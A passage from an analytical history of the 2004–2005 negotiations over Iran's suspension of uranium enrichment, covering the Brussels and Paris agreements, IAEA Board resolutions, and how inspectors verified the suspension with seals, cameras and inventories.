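Iran was slow to carry out the February decision. On 12 March, the day before the Board's resolution, it postponed a round of inspections until the second half of April, saying that staff would be unavailable in the last week before the Iranian New Year. The agency asked it to reconsider, and Iran allowed a visit to the Natanz pilot plant on 29 March. The other visits did not take place until mid-April. Iran said that it had stopped making centrifuge parts on 9 April and that inspectors could start checking the next day.

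Iran had declared nine workshops that made parts. By late May, inspectors had confirmed that three of them had stopped production. Inspectors had not yet visited another three, which belonged to the Defence Industries Organisation, a military body, because Iran and the agency did not agree on terms of access until 22 May. The last three belonged to private companies that were still making parts. Their owners said Iran's atomic energy organisation had not paid them enough compensation for suspending or ending their contracts.

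This may have been a genuine dispute. A different contractor, who had worked on the P-2, also told inspectors that he was withholding information because he was in a dispute with the atomic energy organisation over payment. But the customer was an arm of the Iranian state, so the government could presumably have stopped the work by paying. Iran had also given itself some excuse by promising to suspend the work only "to the furthest extent possible". The Europeans had accepted a promise that depended on private firms, which had taken no part in the talks and stood to lose money from the suspension.

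The IAEA acknowledged in its June report that even full compliance at the nine sites would have proved little, because inspectors could check only the workshops Iran had identified and could not rule out that centrifuge parts were being made elsewhere. The agency doubted that intensive checks were worth the cost and relied mostly on visits at short notice. It usually accounts for uranium, which it can weigh and sample, but centrifuge parts contain none. The agency described their production as "inherently difficult to verify".

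The inspectors could at least record and seal what Iran showed them. During May they inventoried key components at Natanz and sealed them in containers. On 31 May and 1 June they sealed moulds, special steel, high-strength aluminium, the pits for testing centrifuges and the machines for balancing rotors, the cylinders that spin inside centrifuges. Iran asked them to leave ten assembled rotors and a few components unsealed, because it did not regard research and development as part of the suspension.

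### Whether a test counts as production

By spring the conversion plant at Isfahan was nearly ready. In March Iran began "hot tests", meaning trial runs with real uranium, on the units that turn yellowcake into UF4. In a letter of 29 April, it told the IAEA that it would begin testing the UF6 line on 6 May.

On 1 May Iran said it considered this a test, not production. The IAEA replied on 7 May that, given the amount of material involved, the run would "technically amount to the production of feed material". With the UF4 it had in stock, Iran could make about 100 kilograms of UF6, roughly fifty times the amount it had secretly used to test centrifuges at the Kalaye workshop. The IAEA had the stronger argument, because UF6 can be fed into a centrifuge whatever the reason it was made.

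In a letter dated 18 May, Iran stopped relying on the difference between a test and production. It wrote instead that it had "not, at any time, made any undertaking not to produce feed material", and that the voluntary suspension had a "clearly defined scope" which did not include making UF6. The IAEA set out the whole correspondence in its report of 15 November 2004.

Iran's claim that it never made an undertaking is very hard to reconcile with the notice of 10 November 2003. Its claim about scope is stronger. If the December note had replaced the November notice, Iran's reading of its own text was fair, and the IAEA had written in February that the December note "specified the scope" of what the agency was to verify. ElBaradei's definition also supported Iran's claim, since it left out conversion. In its note of August 2005, Iran went further and claimed that the IAEA's staff had originally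 placed the Isfahan plant outside any definition of "enrichment-related" activity, but the agency's plan of 5 December 2003 counts against this.

Iran went ahead and made about 30 kilograms of UF6 in May and June. Rouhani later boasted that talking to the Europeans had created a calm environment in which Iran could finish the work at Isfahan, and some critics took this as proof that he had tricked the Europeans. Jenkins rejects the accusation, arguing that ElBaradei's definition allowed Iran to complete and start the plant without breaching the Tehran agreement. He is right about the agreement, but he does not discuss the November notice, in which Iran had promised the IAEA more than the agreement required.

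### June 2004

On 1 June ElBaradei reported that the decision to make UF6 was "at variance with the Agency's previous understanding" of the suspension, and that verification was not yet comprehensive because some private companies were still making centrifuge equipment. He also reported good progress on several other matters, including access to workshops on military sites.

Britain, France and Germany led the drafting of the resolution that followed. Kerr reports in *Global Nuclear Agency Rebukes Iran* that they worked closely with Washington and that the drafting was less contentious than in November or March. An American official told him that the United States had "learned a lesson". The Americans wanted a deadline and a "trigger mechanism", but the Europeans refused both.

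In the resolution it adopted on 18 June, the Board acknowledged that inspectors had reached every location they had asked to see and welcomed Iran's voluntary decisions, but "deplored" that Iran's cooperation had not been as full, timely and proactive as it should have been. The Board called on Iran to stop making UF6 and all centrifuge components "immediately". It also asked Iran to reconsider production testing at Isfahan and its plan to build a heavy-water research reactor, which American officials feared Iran wanted for weapons.

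Iran answered within a week. In a letter to ElBaradei dated 23 June, it said it would suspend the "expanded voluntary measures" of February. From 29 June it would resume making centrifuge parts and assembling and testing centrifuges, "under IAEA supervision". It informed the three European governments on 24 June. US Under Secretary of State John Bolton told lawmakers that Iran was not making the parts to use "as knickknacks in Iranian living rooms", according to Dawn's *Iran to resume making centrifuge parts* (2004).

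The withdrawal was orderly. ElBaradei wrote back that he hoped Iran would keep building confidence. Iran sent a list of the seals to be removed and asked whether the inspectors or its own operators should remove them. On 29 June the agency agreed that the operators could do it without inspectors present, and in July Iran handed back 40 seals, according to the IAEA's report of 1 September 2004. Some of these seals had been in place for only about four weeks. The agency had little choice but to agree to their removal, since Iran had placed the equipment under seal voluntarily.

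Iran did not restart enrichment. Inspectors confirmed that it had run no centrifuges at the pilot plant, put no more gas into them and installed no new ones. Iran's foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, said at a press conference on 31 July that the October suspension continued but that Iran no longer considered itself bound by the Brussels agreement. Radio Farda (2004), an American-funded Persian-language station, also reported that *Jumhuri-ye Islami*, the newspaper that had called the Tehran deal a disgrace, now described the Brussels deal as void because Iran's negotiators had signed it without proper authority.

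### Two accounts of the breakdown

Iran's main complaint was that Europe had not kept its side of the February bargain. On 27 June Hamid Reza Asefi, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said the three governments had agreed to "close our case at the IAEA" in June. MEMRI, an American organisation that translates Middle Eastern media, describes the Brussels terms in much the same way. Two European diplomats told Kerr that no such agreement existed or could exist, because any member of the Board may raise any issue at any time.

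If Iran quoted the commitment accurately, both sides overstated their case. The three governments had promised to work for an outcome, which they could not have guaranteed with three votes out of 35. But they had still committed themselves to an effort meant to take Iran off the Board's regular agenda. They then drafted a resolution that deplored Iran's conduct and added a request about a reactor, which is hard to reconcile with seeking recognition for Iran's efforts. According to a European diplomat, Iran's letter of 24 June linked its decision to the passages on the reactor and the conversion plant. Asefi gave his explanation three days later. Iran may have had more than one reason, or it may have chosen the best one afterward.

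Iran also complained that the technology promised in Tehran had not arrived. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists this complaint alongside the European charge that Iran was still hiding information. Iran's complaint was weak because the ministers had made access to technology conditional on resolving all international concerns, and nobody outside Iran thought that had happened by June 2004.

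The Europeans pointed out that the suspension was incomplete in February and still incomplete in June. They also pointed to Iran's failure to include its P-2 centrifuge designs in the October declaration. Iran admitted having the designs only on 20 January, after the IAEA had worked out from former Iranian officials and investigations in other countries that it probably had them. Iran first blamed the omission on time pressure, an explanation the IAEA found "difficult to comprehend". After June 2003, Iran had also moved the P-2 equipment to the same Tehran company where it was hiding equipment taken from the Kalaye workshop.

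In March Zamaninia offered another explanation and denied that Iran had ever meant to blame time pressure. He said Iranian officials had believed that the October declaration should cover only centrifuge work involving nuclear material, and that they could report the P-2 later under the Additional Protocol. This is possible, since Iran said it had tested the P-2 without uranium. But Iran had called the declaration a "complete centrifuge R&D chronology", which should have included its most advanced design.

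Iran's account kept changing until just before the June meeting. Iran had said it made all its P-2 components itself in a private workshop, but in April and May it acknowledged importing magnets from Asia and making rotors at a site owned by the Defence Industries Organisation. The private contractor had also asked a European middleman about 4,000 magnets and mentioned larger orders to come. He said he had inflated the numbers to attract the supplier's interest. Inspectors wanted to know how an order that large fitted a research programme that, according to Iran, had produced seven rotors. They were still getting answers on 30 May, two days before ElBaradei's report.

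This made it very difficult for the Europeans to argue that the case was ready for routine treatment. Iran had made it harder still by postponing the March visits, which left the laboratories too little time to analyse the samples before the Board met. The British government later described Iran's cooperation as "mixed and incomplete", in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office collection, which seems fair. Iran could often point to some text that supported its position on the scope of the suspension, but it had no good defence on the P-2. Without the P-2, the Europeans would have had a much weaker excuse for failing to deliver in June.

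In *IAEA Board Welcomes EU-Iran Agreement*, an analysis for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado date the breakdown earlier, to Iran's announcement that it would make UF6. They write that the Europeans regarded this as a breach and considered the bargain void, and that Iran then accused the Europeans of having broken it. A European diplomat made a more serious complaint to Kerr, saying that in October 2003 Iran had accepted an unwritten "understanding" that it would eventually dismantle its fuel plants in return for a guaranteed supply of fuel. Mousavian says Iran refused such an offer. One anonymous remark, made the day after Iran's letter reached the three capitals, is not enough to overturn Mousavian's account, especially as Iranian officials had been calling the suspension temporary since the week they agreed to it.

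According to Jenkins, the original mistake was made in Tehran, where nobody insisted on linking the suspension to the completion of the IAEA's investigation. In Brussels the two sides tried to create this link by aiming for the IAEA Board's June meeting. But they tied Iran's reward to a date, and the investigation was still unfinished when that date arrived.

### Rotors without seals

Iran had said that it would resume work on centrifuges "under IAEA supervision". By mid-August it had assembled and tested about 70 new rotors and shown them to inspectors. The IAEA proposed to seal them, but Iran did not agree. In its report of 1 September, the agency warned that without seals its supervision "cannot be considered effective", and it repeated the warning in November.

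A seal shows inspectors whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit, though it does not prevent anyone from opening it. Seals matter for rotors because the IAEA's other tools hardly work on them. A rotor that has never held uranium gas does not appear in nuclear material accounts and carries no uranium for a swab to detect. At the Natanz pilot plant, the IAEA had cameras in the cascade hall, seals on the UF6 and monthly inspections, so it could say with some confidence that the machines were idle. If rotors were unsealed, it could count only the ones Iran showed it during a visit. Between visits, Iran could move tested rotors to an undeclared site, and inspectors who could not be sure how many it had made would have trouble noticing that some were missing.

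Iran was therefore offering to let the IAEA watch some of the work but not keep track of the rotors produced. Sealing the tested rotors would have prevented Iran from installing them without the agency's knowledge, but it would not have slowed the assembly of new ones. Iran's refusal left the agency unable to rule out a plan to divert the rotors, though it does not prove that Iran had one.

In the same September report, the agency could still say it had seen nothing inconsistent with "Iran's current suspension undertakings". The word "current" mattered because Iran had withdrawn its February promise, so making parts no longer contradicted any undertaking. The IAEA extended this finding even to Isfahan, where Iran had made UF6 that summer. In June the agency had described the plan to make it as at variance with its understanding, but by September it was checking Iran against a narrower set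 of promises.

### The September demand

In late July, officials from the three European governments met Iranian negotiators in Paris but did not restore the February terms. On 14 August, Iran notified the IAEA that it would begin a much larger test at Isfahan on 19 August, using 37 tonnes of yellowcake.

On 18 September the Board adopted its fifth resolution on Iran in just over a year. It "deeply regretted" that the suspension had fallen "significantly short of the Agency's understanding of the scope of those commitments" and that Iran had since reversed part of it. The governors judged Iran's conduct against the agency's understanding of the promises, and so avoided ruling on what Iran had actually promised.

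They left much less room for interpretation about what Iran should do next. They considered it necessary that Iran "immediately suspend all enrichment-related activities", and they listed the ones in dispute: making or importing centrifuge components, assembling and testing centrifuges, and producing feed material, "including through tests or production" at Isfahan. The IAEA was to verify the halt and report before the Board met on 25 November. The phrase about tests ruled out Iran's argument of 1 May, and the reference to feed material ruled out its argument of 18 May.

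The resolution did not make the suspension compulsory. The governors called the halt necessary "to promote confidence", which is a political reason, and, as in September 2003, they did not apply the words "essential and urgent" to it. Rouhani focused on this point in his reply the next day. "Iran will not accept any obligations concerning the suspension of enrichment," he said, in Dawn's *Iran rejects IAEA resolution* (2004). According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2004), he told reporters that Iran had "never committed to any suspension" and would end snap inspections if the Board referred it to the Security Council.

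In context, Rouhani's remark about never having committed to anything was a rejection of a legal duty. Taken literally, it would contradict the previous ten months. He added that Iran could accept a suspension if it came about "through negotiations" and remained voluntary. So Iran was willing to discuss the list as long as the Board did not impose it. Two months later, the Europeans got Iran to agree to language that, as Arms Control Today's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* noted, was similar to the Board's.

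## The Paris Agreement of November 2004 and how it was verified

In its September resolution, the Board warned that it would decide at its November session whether "further steps" were appropriate (IAEA, 2004). These could include referral to the UN Security Council. The Europeans met Iranian negotiators several times that autumn and, Arms Control Today reported, told them that without a new suspension agreement they would support the American effort to take the case there. The two sides settled a text on 14 November and signed it in Paris the next day, ten days before the Board met.

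### What the governments signed

The agreement takes up two pages of the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives of France* (2004). Iran undertook to "continue and extend" its suspension to all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities. The drafters listed four groups of activity so that nobody would have to ask the IAEA again what the suspension covered. Iran would not make or import centrifuges or their parts; assemble, install, test or run centrifuges; separate plutonium, or build or operate a plant for doing so; or carry out tests or production at any uranium conversion plant.

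The ban on making parts and assembling machines closed the gap that had let Iran keep building rotors for much of the previous year. In September the Board had asked Iran to stop producing UF6. The conversion clause went further and covered everything the Isfahan plant made, including UF4.

The list does not mention the heavy-water reactor planned at Arak, which the Board had twice asked Iran to reconsider because it could produce plutonium. Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado worried that Iran might pursue another enrichment method, because the list's detailed enrichment items cover only gas centrifuges. That omission seems less serious, since the items follow a general promise to suspend "all" enrichment-related work, which would include enrichment by laser. The drafters also left out the word "research", which caused trouble within a week.

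The Europeans recognised Iran's rights under the NPT "exercised in conformity with its obligations under the Treaty ...". Iran could cite "without discrimination" against governments that accepted enrichment elsewhere but not in Iran. The Europeans could cite "its obligations under the Treaty", which covers Article III, on safeguards, where Iran's documented failures fell. The conformity clause in Article IV does not cover Article III. Whether or not the drafters intended it, the broader wording suited the argument that a country with a bad safeguards record could not yet claim the full use of its rights. The agreement's clause on rights did not mention enrichment. In August 2005 Iran complained, in a note that the IAEA circulated, that the Europeans had yet to honour the clause.

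Europe's offers came in two parts, the first of which would take effect at once or nearly so. Once inspectors had verified the suspension, the EU would resume talks on a trade and cooperation agreement. The three governments would "actively support" the opening of Iran's accession talks at the World Trade Organization, and would support inviting Iran to join an IAEA expert group on sharing fuel plants between countries. They would also support ElBaradei in reporting to the Board when he saw fit. This pledge put into writing much of what Iran thought Europe had promised in February and failed to deliver in June. A European diplomat told Arms Control Today that it might make little practical difference, because the Europeans expected regular reports anyway.

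The larger rewards depended on a second agreement that still had to be negotiated. Iran would give "objective guarantees" that its programme was exclusively peaceful, and Europe would give "firm guarantees" on nuclear, technological and economic cooperation and "firm commitments" on security. A steering committee would start the talks in the first half of December, set up three working groups and meet again within three months. The diplomat's examples of what Iran might get included a replacement for the heavy-water reactor, a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel, investment in oil and gas, and better transport links.

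Europe could not deliver all of this alone. Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado pointed out that sharing nuclear technology and admitting Iran to the World Trade Organization both needed American support, and that the United States had taken no active part in the negotiations.

### What "voluntary" did for each side

The Europeans recognised the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". This was the most useful sentence in the text for Iran's negotiators, because it meant Iran could stop without admitting a duty to stop, and could restart without breaking a treaty. It also helped them avoid submitting the deal to parliament. According to RFE/RL, Rouhani told reporters on 16 November that this was a preliminary document and needed no parliamentary approval, although any long-term agreement would.

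He needed the help, because deputies called him back for another closed session the next day. Ali Larijani, the Supreme Leader's representative on the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had given up a "pearl" for a "bonbon". He argued that European help with the World Trade Organization was a one-time favour, while Iran had to keep the suspension going every day. Hussein Shariatmadari wrote in the newspaper *Kayhan* that the negotiators had been "swindled" and had retreated from Iran's own red line. Khamenei defined the red line differently, saying that Iran would never abandon its nuclear activities and that the talks had respected this. He was right about the talks, since Iran could end the suspension when it chose.

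The Europeans accepted the word "voluntary" because they had no legal basis for anything stronger. Iran was allowed to enrich uranium under inspection, and the diplomat who spoke to Arms Control Today conceded that Europe had to offer "inducements" because dismantling the plants went beyond what the IAEA required of Iran. Calling the halt voluntary also let the Europeans avoid a dispute over Article IV that they might have lost.

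The three governments kept the threat of referral, though. The same diplomat said that they would not support referral as long as the suspension held, but the agreement does not include this promise, and Jack Straw said publicly that they reserved the right to change their minds. The suspension was therefore voluntary in law but hardly so in practice, because Iran risked referral if it ended it.

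Because the suspension was voluntary, the Europeans could not accuse Iran of a legal breach if it restarted, so they needed another ground for going to the Security Council. They had one in the reporting failures that Iran had admitted in 2003. In a statement after the restart in 2005, the EU Presidency acknowledged that Iran's commitments had "made it possible for the Board to hold back" from reporting its non-compliance two years earlier. Iran's penalty for ending the suspension would therefore be a delayed punishment for those earlier failures. The threat was workable, but only as long as the failures could still be used against Iran, and it gave Iran good reason to complain that the Europeans were treating a voluntary step as a duty.

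### Twenty sets of components

The agreement nearly failed in its second week. In letters of 21 and 24 November, Iran told the IAEA that it would put all essential centrifuge components under seal by the 24th, except for up to 20 sets that it would use for research and development. It offered inspectors access and the parts' identification numbers, and said it did not intend to use nuclear material in the tests. ElBaradei told the governors on 25 November that inspectors had verified the suspension with this one exception (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, 2004).

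Twenty centrifuges could not have produced a useful amount of enriched uranium. But operators use test machines to learn how to balance rotors and keep them from breaking at full speed, and they can learn much of this without uranium. An exemption for research would therefore have let Iran improve its centrifuges while the suspension stopped it from expanding its programme.

Iran had taken the same position in May 2004, when it asked inspectors to leave ten rotors unsealed for research. According to Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado, it now argued that the Paris terms did not prevent research either. That argument is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which bans the "assembly, installation, testing or operation" of centrifuges and makes no exception for tests without gas.

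The Board had planned to meet for two days, but the delegations went on negotiating through the weekend. On Sunday 28 November Iran wrote to ElBaradei that the IAEA could place the 20 sets under surveillance and that it would "not conduct any testing" of them. Inspectors set up cameras the next day, and ElBaradei (2004) reported in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* that all the necessary measures were in place. Iran had avoided having these parts sealed like the rest, but could not touch them without being filmed. At the end of August 2005 they were still in storage under the cameras at the Natanz pilot plant.

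The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring* reported that Iran dropped the demand after winning changes to the three European governments' draft resolution. A key change stressed that the suspension was voluntary and "non-legally binding". Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado saw the episode as a familiar Iranian tactic of hedging at the last minute, and Iran may well have raised the 20 sets partly to have something to trade. If so, it got little in return, because the Europeans had already conceded in Paris that the suspension was not a legal obligation.

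### The resolution of 29 November

The IAEA Board adopted the resolution, GOV/2004/90, without a vote. The governors described the suspension in the first paragraph as voluntary and not legally binding, and stressed in the same sentence that its "full and sustained implementation" was "essential to addressing outstanding issues".

Each side later quoted the part of the Board's wording that supported its position. When Iran restarted the Isfahan plant in August 2005, Britain, speaking for the European Union, reminded the Board that it had called the suspension essential. Iran had already rejected that argument in its note of 1 August, saying that no wording by the Board could turn a voluntary measure "into an essential element for anything".

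Iran was wrong on the logic, because a voluntary step can still be essential. The Board could consistently tell Iran that it was free to restart and that its case would not be settled if it did. But Iran was right on the law. The Board had not used the full phrase "essential and urgent", which would have invoked Article 18 of the Safeguards Agreement, and in an August 2005 resolution it urged Iran to resume the suspension "on the same voluntary, non-legally binding basis". A UN news report, Scoop's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Urges Iran To Reverse Decision Resuming Uranium Conversion*, added that with IAEA cameras in place the restart would not breach the NPT.

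Iran could have made the better objection that a suspension would not help inspectors settle the main issues outstanding in November 2004, which were about the past. Inspectors still had to find out where the particles of enriched uranium had come from and how much work Iran had done on its two centrifuge designs. For that they needed documents, interviews and samples from other countries. The suspension was essential to the governors' confidence in Iran, which is a political matter, but the resolution did not clearly separate this from the inspectors' investigation.

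The governors asked ElBaradei to tell them if Iran did not fully sustain the suspension or prevented inspectors from verifying it, but they did not specify what would happen then. Washington had wanted a "hard trigger" with clear consequences, but a European diplomat told Arms Control Today that other members would not have accepted all the American demands. The Board also dropped its usual closing statement that it would "remain seized" of the matter, and asked for reports "as appropriate" instead of by the next meeting. Jackie Sanders, the head of the American delegation, responded that any UN member could bring a threat to peace before the Security Council and that the United States reserved all its options. Khatami called the outcome a "definite defeat for our enemies".

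### Three formulas for how long a suspension lasts

| Text | When the suspension ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution, September 2003 | When ElBaradei has given the assurances member states require and Iran has satisfactorily applied the Additional Protocol | Inspectors report, then governments judge |
| Tehran statement, October 2003 | Not stated | Nobody named; in practice either side |
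| Paris Agreement, November 2004 | Iran sustains it "while negotiations proceed" on a long-term agreement | Nobody named; in practice either side |

The 2003 Tehran declaration did not say how long the suspension would last. The Paris Agreement improved on it in one respect. Iran promised to maintain the suspension while talks continued, so it could no longer restart enrichment at will during the talks and claim to be keeping its word.

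But the formula gave the two sides opposite interests in the pace of the talks. Each month of negotiation gave the Europeans another month without enrichment in Iran, which was most of what they wanted, so they had little reason to hurry. Iran lost a month of enrichment work each time, and under the text it could end the suspension only by reaching an agreement or declaring that the talks had failed. Iran's note of August 2005 accused the Europeans of dragging out the talks until permanent cessation became "a fait accompli". Whether or not they planned this, the formula gave them an incentive to do it.

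The word "proceed" was also vague, since the text does not explain whether talks are proceeding if the parties meet regularly but agree on nothing. Rouhani told reporters that Iran would no longer be committed if the talks broke down or reached a dead end. Sirous Nasseri, another member of the Iranian delegation, said that the suspension would continue while negotiations "move forward", which requires more than continued talks. Iranian leaders also had a rough time limit in mind. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, suggested a ceiling of six months, and Rouhani spoke of "a few months", adding that there was "no talk of years". None of this was in the agreement, which set a date for a progress review but no end date.

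Under the Paris formula, the end of the suspension also no longer depended on the inspectors' findings. Even if the IAEA had cleared Iran completely in the spring of 2005, Iran would still have been expected to wait for a long-term agreement. The Europeans nevertheless went back to the older test when it suited them. The EU Presidency complained that Iran had abandoned the suspension "well before the resolution by the Agency of all the issues", a condition the three governments had not written into the Paris text.

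In August 2005 the two sides disagreed about how long the suspension had lasted. Iran counted nearly 20 months. The EU Presidency counted 8 months out of 22, because it included only the time when every enrichment-related activity had stopped.

### Would an inspectors' test have worked?

Peter Jenkins, who signed the letter that sent the Paris text to the IAEA, later argued that the suspension should have lasted until the agency completed its investigations under the Additional Protocol. In the article that defends Rouhani against the charge of deceit, he reasons that Iran suspended enrichment because other governments had lost confidence in its intentions. An IAEA assurance that Iran had declared all its nuclear material and plants would, in his view, have restored that confidence. Jenkins thinks all but a handful of IAEA members would then have accepted civil enrichment under inspection,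 and that the remaining few could not have persuaded the Security Council to impose a halt.

In a report dated 15 November 2004, the day of the Paris signing, the IAEA accounted for all of Iran's declared material but could not yet rule out undeclared material or activities. It warned that ruling these out normally takes a long time after an Additional Protocol comes into force, and would take longer in Iran because of its past concealment. Iran's protocol was not in force because parliament had not ratified it.

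Later reports support the warning. In September 2005, after two and a half years of intensive inspections, the agency still could not clarify some important issues. That November, ElBaradei called the clarification "overdue" in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2005). In March 2006, Jenkins (2006), speaking for the three governments in *Statement by U.K. Ambassador Peter Jenkins to the IAEA*, found "only modest progress" on many serious questions. In June 2008, ElBaradei (2008) said in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the one major issue remaining was allegations that Iran had studied how to build a weapon. But by then Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so the later years are poor evidence of how fast inspectors could have worked with a cooperative government.

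If Iran was thinking in terms of months, it would probably have refused a test that inspectors expected to take years. Some of the delay was also outside Iran's control. To find out whether the enriched particles had arrived on imported parts, as Iran said, the agency needed to sample old components from Pakistan, the supplier country, which the agency did not name. It reached a basic understanding on this in November 2004, received components in May 2005 and finished the analysis in early August. The results tended to support Iran's account of most of the high-enriched uranium, but by then Iran was already restarting the Isfahan plant.

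Iran itself caused considerable delay. In January 2005 it showed inspectors a handwritten page recording a foreign middleman's 1987 offer, which included plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges and equipment for casting uranium. Inspectors repeatedly asked for the original documents, but Iran said the page was all there was. Shipping papers then suggested that deliveries of centrifuge parts had begun in January 1994, nine months before the date Iran had given for its first meeting with the suppliers.

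This is also the best argument for Jenkins's test. Iran could not shorten the suspension under the Paris formula by answering inspectors' questions faster, whereas every honest answer would have shortened it under his test.

The IAEA's authority covers nuclear material, and the agency acknowledged that it had little legal power to investigate weapons work that involved none. Inspectors might therefore have been able to certify that Iran had declared all its uranium without resolving suspicions about warhead design. Jenkins assumes that most governments would have accepted that certification. His own government might not have accepted it in 2004, because it wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether, and setting a test that Iran could pass would have meant agreeing in advance to let Iran enrich if it passed.

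A staged version might have been more practical, letting Iran restart conversion at Isfahan first, with the finished UF6 under seal, and the centrifuges at Natanz later. By November 2004 the agency was treating its remaining questions about conversion as routine, but its questions about centrifuges were far from resolved. On balance, Jenkins is right that inspectors should have had a part in ending the suspension, because both sides could then have appealed to a third party. But he greatly understates how long it would have taken to get a clean certificate.

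### Inventory, seals and cameras

Iran's letter of 14 November invited the IAEA to verify the suspension from 22 November, and Iran used the time before then to produce UF6. Inspectors who visited Isfahan in October had seen no sign of UF6 from the large test that began in August, but by 22 November Iran had made 3.5 tonnes of it, roughly 80 times what it had produced by June. Press reports that Iran had rushed to convert 22 tonnes of uranium into UF6 greatly overstated the amount. Iran had also kept assembling centrifuge rotors, and there were 1,274 at Natanz by 10 October.

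The inspectors began with a baseline inventory of everything that was supposed to stay in place. Goldschmidt (2005), in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*, told the Board that before 22 November they had listed all the UF6, the essential centrifuge components, the main raw materials and equipment, and the assembled rotors at the workshops Iran had declared. They then put these under seals or cameras. After that they only had to check for changes, which is much easier than working out each time what a country has.

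IAEA inspectors visited the Natanz pilot plant every month. They reviewed the camera recordings from the cascade hall to check that nobody had installed more centrifuges, and they checked and replaced the seals on equipment and uranium. On 22 November they fitted seals and other tamper-indicating devices at Isfahan so that they could tell if anyone fed in more uranium or made more UF6. They also sealed the points where operators could draw off the gas left in the pipes, and pointed cameras at those points.

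Between 21 and 25 April 2005, after Iran had cleaned out the plant, inspectors measured all the uranium at Isfahan and compared it with what had gone in. The difference was less than 1 per cent, which the IAEA considered acceptable for a plant of that size. Iran had fed in 37 tonnes of yellowcake, so at most about 370 kilograms was unaccounted for. That much would contain less than 3 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency uses 25 kilograms as its yardstick for one bomb.

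During their visits to Iran, the inspectors chose at random which of the workshops that had made centrifuge parts to check. In *Statement by U.S. Ambassador Jackie Wolcott Sanders to the IAEA Board*, Sanders (2005) wanted them to cover every declared workshop. More visits would have helped only a little, because the owner of a declared workshop who doesn't know when inspectors will come already has a reason to comply, and the agency had acknowledged in June 2004 that it could not rule out undeclared workshops.

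Hidden sites were the system's main weakness, because a baseline includes only what a country shows inspectors. If Iran had moved some rotors elsewhere while it was assembling them without IAEA seals, the new seals would have covered an incomplete set. There is no evidence that Iran did this.

American officials focused on this possibility. In a report released on 23 November, the CIA judged that inspections would most likely keep Iran from using the inspected plants for weapons, but that Iran could use the same technology at secret locations. A State Department official told Arms Control Today that it was a "safe bet" such locations existed. If American officials knew where they might be, they were not telling the inspectors. ElBaradei complained in February 2005 that governments had given his agency little new information, according to Arms Control Today's *Europeans: Iran Honoring Agreement*.

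### Disputes at the edges

The suspension held within those limits. In late February 2005 a European diplomat told Arms Control Today that Iran was honouring the agreement, though it was "picking at the edges". The Board's March meeting was the first in almost eighteen months at which members discussed Iran without a written report or a draft resolution. ElBaradei's June *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2005) described monitoring of all aspects of the suspension and reported no breach.

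One dispute concerned quality control. In December and January, inspectors found staff at Farayand Technique, a company that worked on centrifuges, checking bellows, springs and casing supports. Iran had declared these parts, but the agency had not sealed them because it did not class them as essential. Iran said the suspension did not cover such checks, then put them on hold until it could discuss the matter with the Europeans. In Iran Watch's *Iran Dismayed at E.U.-3 Statement to IAEA Board of Governors* (2005), Iran's delegate described the checks as preventive maintenance. Sanders found it hard to see how they were consistent with a ban on testing. The Paris text bans the testing of centrifuges but not of loose parts, which supports Iran's position. However, it also bans the manufacture of parts, and checking them is usually the last step in making them.

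Iran had started digging a tunnel at Isfahan in September 2004 to store nuclear material. Its rules with the IAEA required it to report such plans as soon as it decided on them, but the agency did not receive its letter until 13 December, two days before inspectors visited the site. Iran called this at most an inadvertent error. Storing uranium underground did not violate the suspension, but late notice was the kind of failure that had caused the crisis. In September 2005 the agency listed it as the only new failure since November 2004.

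Iran also kept building. In March inspectors saw that construction of the Arak reactor had begun, which the Paris Agreement did not forbid. On 9 May they found building work under way in the underground cascade hall at Natanz and in the ventilation building above it. Iran said this was civil construction and outside the suspension. The Paris list gives that reading some support, because it bans building plutonium plants but does not mention building enrichment plants. But Iran had promised to "continue" its existing suspension as well as extend it. ElBaradei's 2003 definition of that suspension had covered building an enrichment plant, and Iran's own notice in November 2003 had promised to stop all activities at Natanz. The work went on through the summer, and no one objected strongly enough to threaten the talks.

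The dispute over UF4 had the most practical effect. When the suspension began, much of the uranium at Isfahan was in intermediate compounds, and Iran had written on 14 November that it would bring this material to a "safe, secure and stable state, not beyond UF4". ElBaradei expected the work to take a month, but it took until 18 February. Sanders told the Board that this work was inconsistent with a promise to stop "all tests or production" at conversion plants, and she was right about the wording. She was less fair in accusing Iran of rushing to load 37 tonnes of uranium in the days before the suspension, since the plant had already taken in 22.5 tonnes by mid-October.

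Iran had at least announced what it was doing, and the inspectors verified and sealed the product. But UF4 is only one step from UF6, and Iran spent the first three months of the suspension finishing a stock of UF4 that contained 21 tonnes of uranium. By 29 August 2005, less than three weeks after it removed the seals from the rest of the plant, it had converted some of that stock into UF6 containing about 6.8 tonnes of uranium.

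## The talks on a permanent settlement, December 2004 to July 2005

Iran had promised to keep its enrichment work suspended while the two sides negotiated a long-term agreement. Ministers opened those negotiations in Brussels on 13 December 2004. Officials split the work among three groups, one on nuclear issues, one on political and security issues, and one on technology and economic cooperation. A steering committee of more senior officials oversaw the groups and first met in Paris on 23 March 2005. In a joint communiqué, the E3 and Iran (2005) described the committee's job as reviewing progress, picking out measures that could start before an overall agreement, and planning further work.

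Trade and security were the easier subjects. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Offer Fails to End EU-Iran Impasse* quotes a letter of 10 March in which the three foreign ministers mentioned "some common ground" on terrorism and drug trafficking. They also mentioned an offer of technical help with Iran's application to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but admitted that the talks overall were moving more slowly than they wished. The nuclear group could not agree on the meaning of "objective guarantees", which the Paris Agreement had left undefined.

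### Limits on enrichment, or none at all

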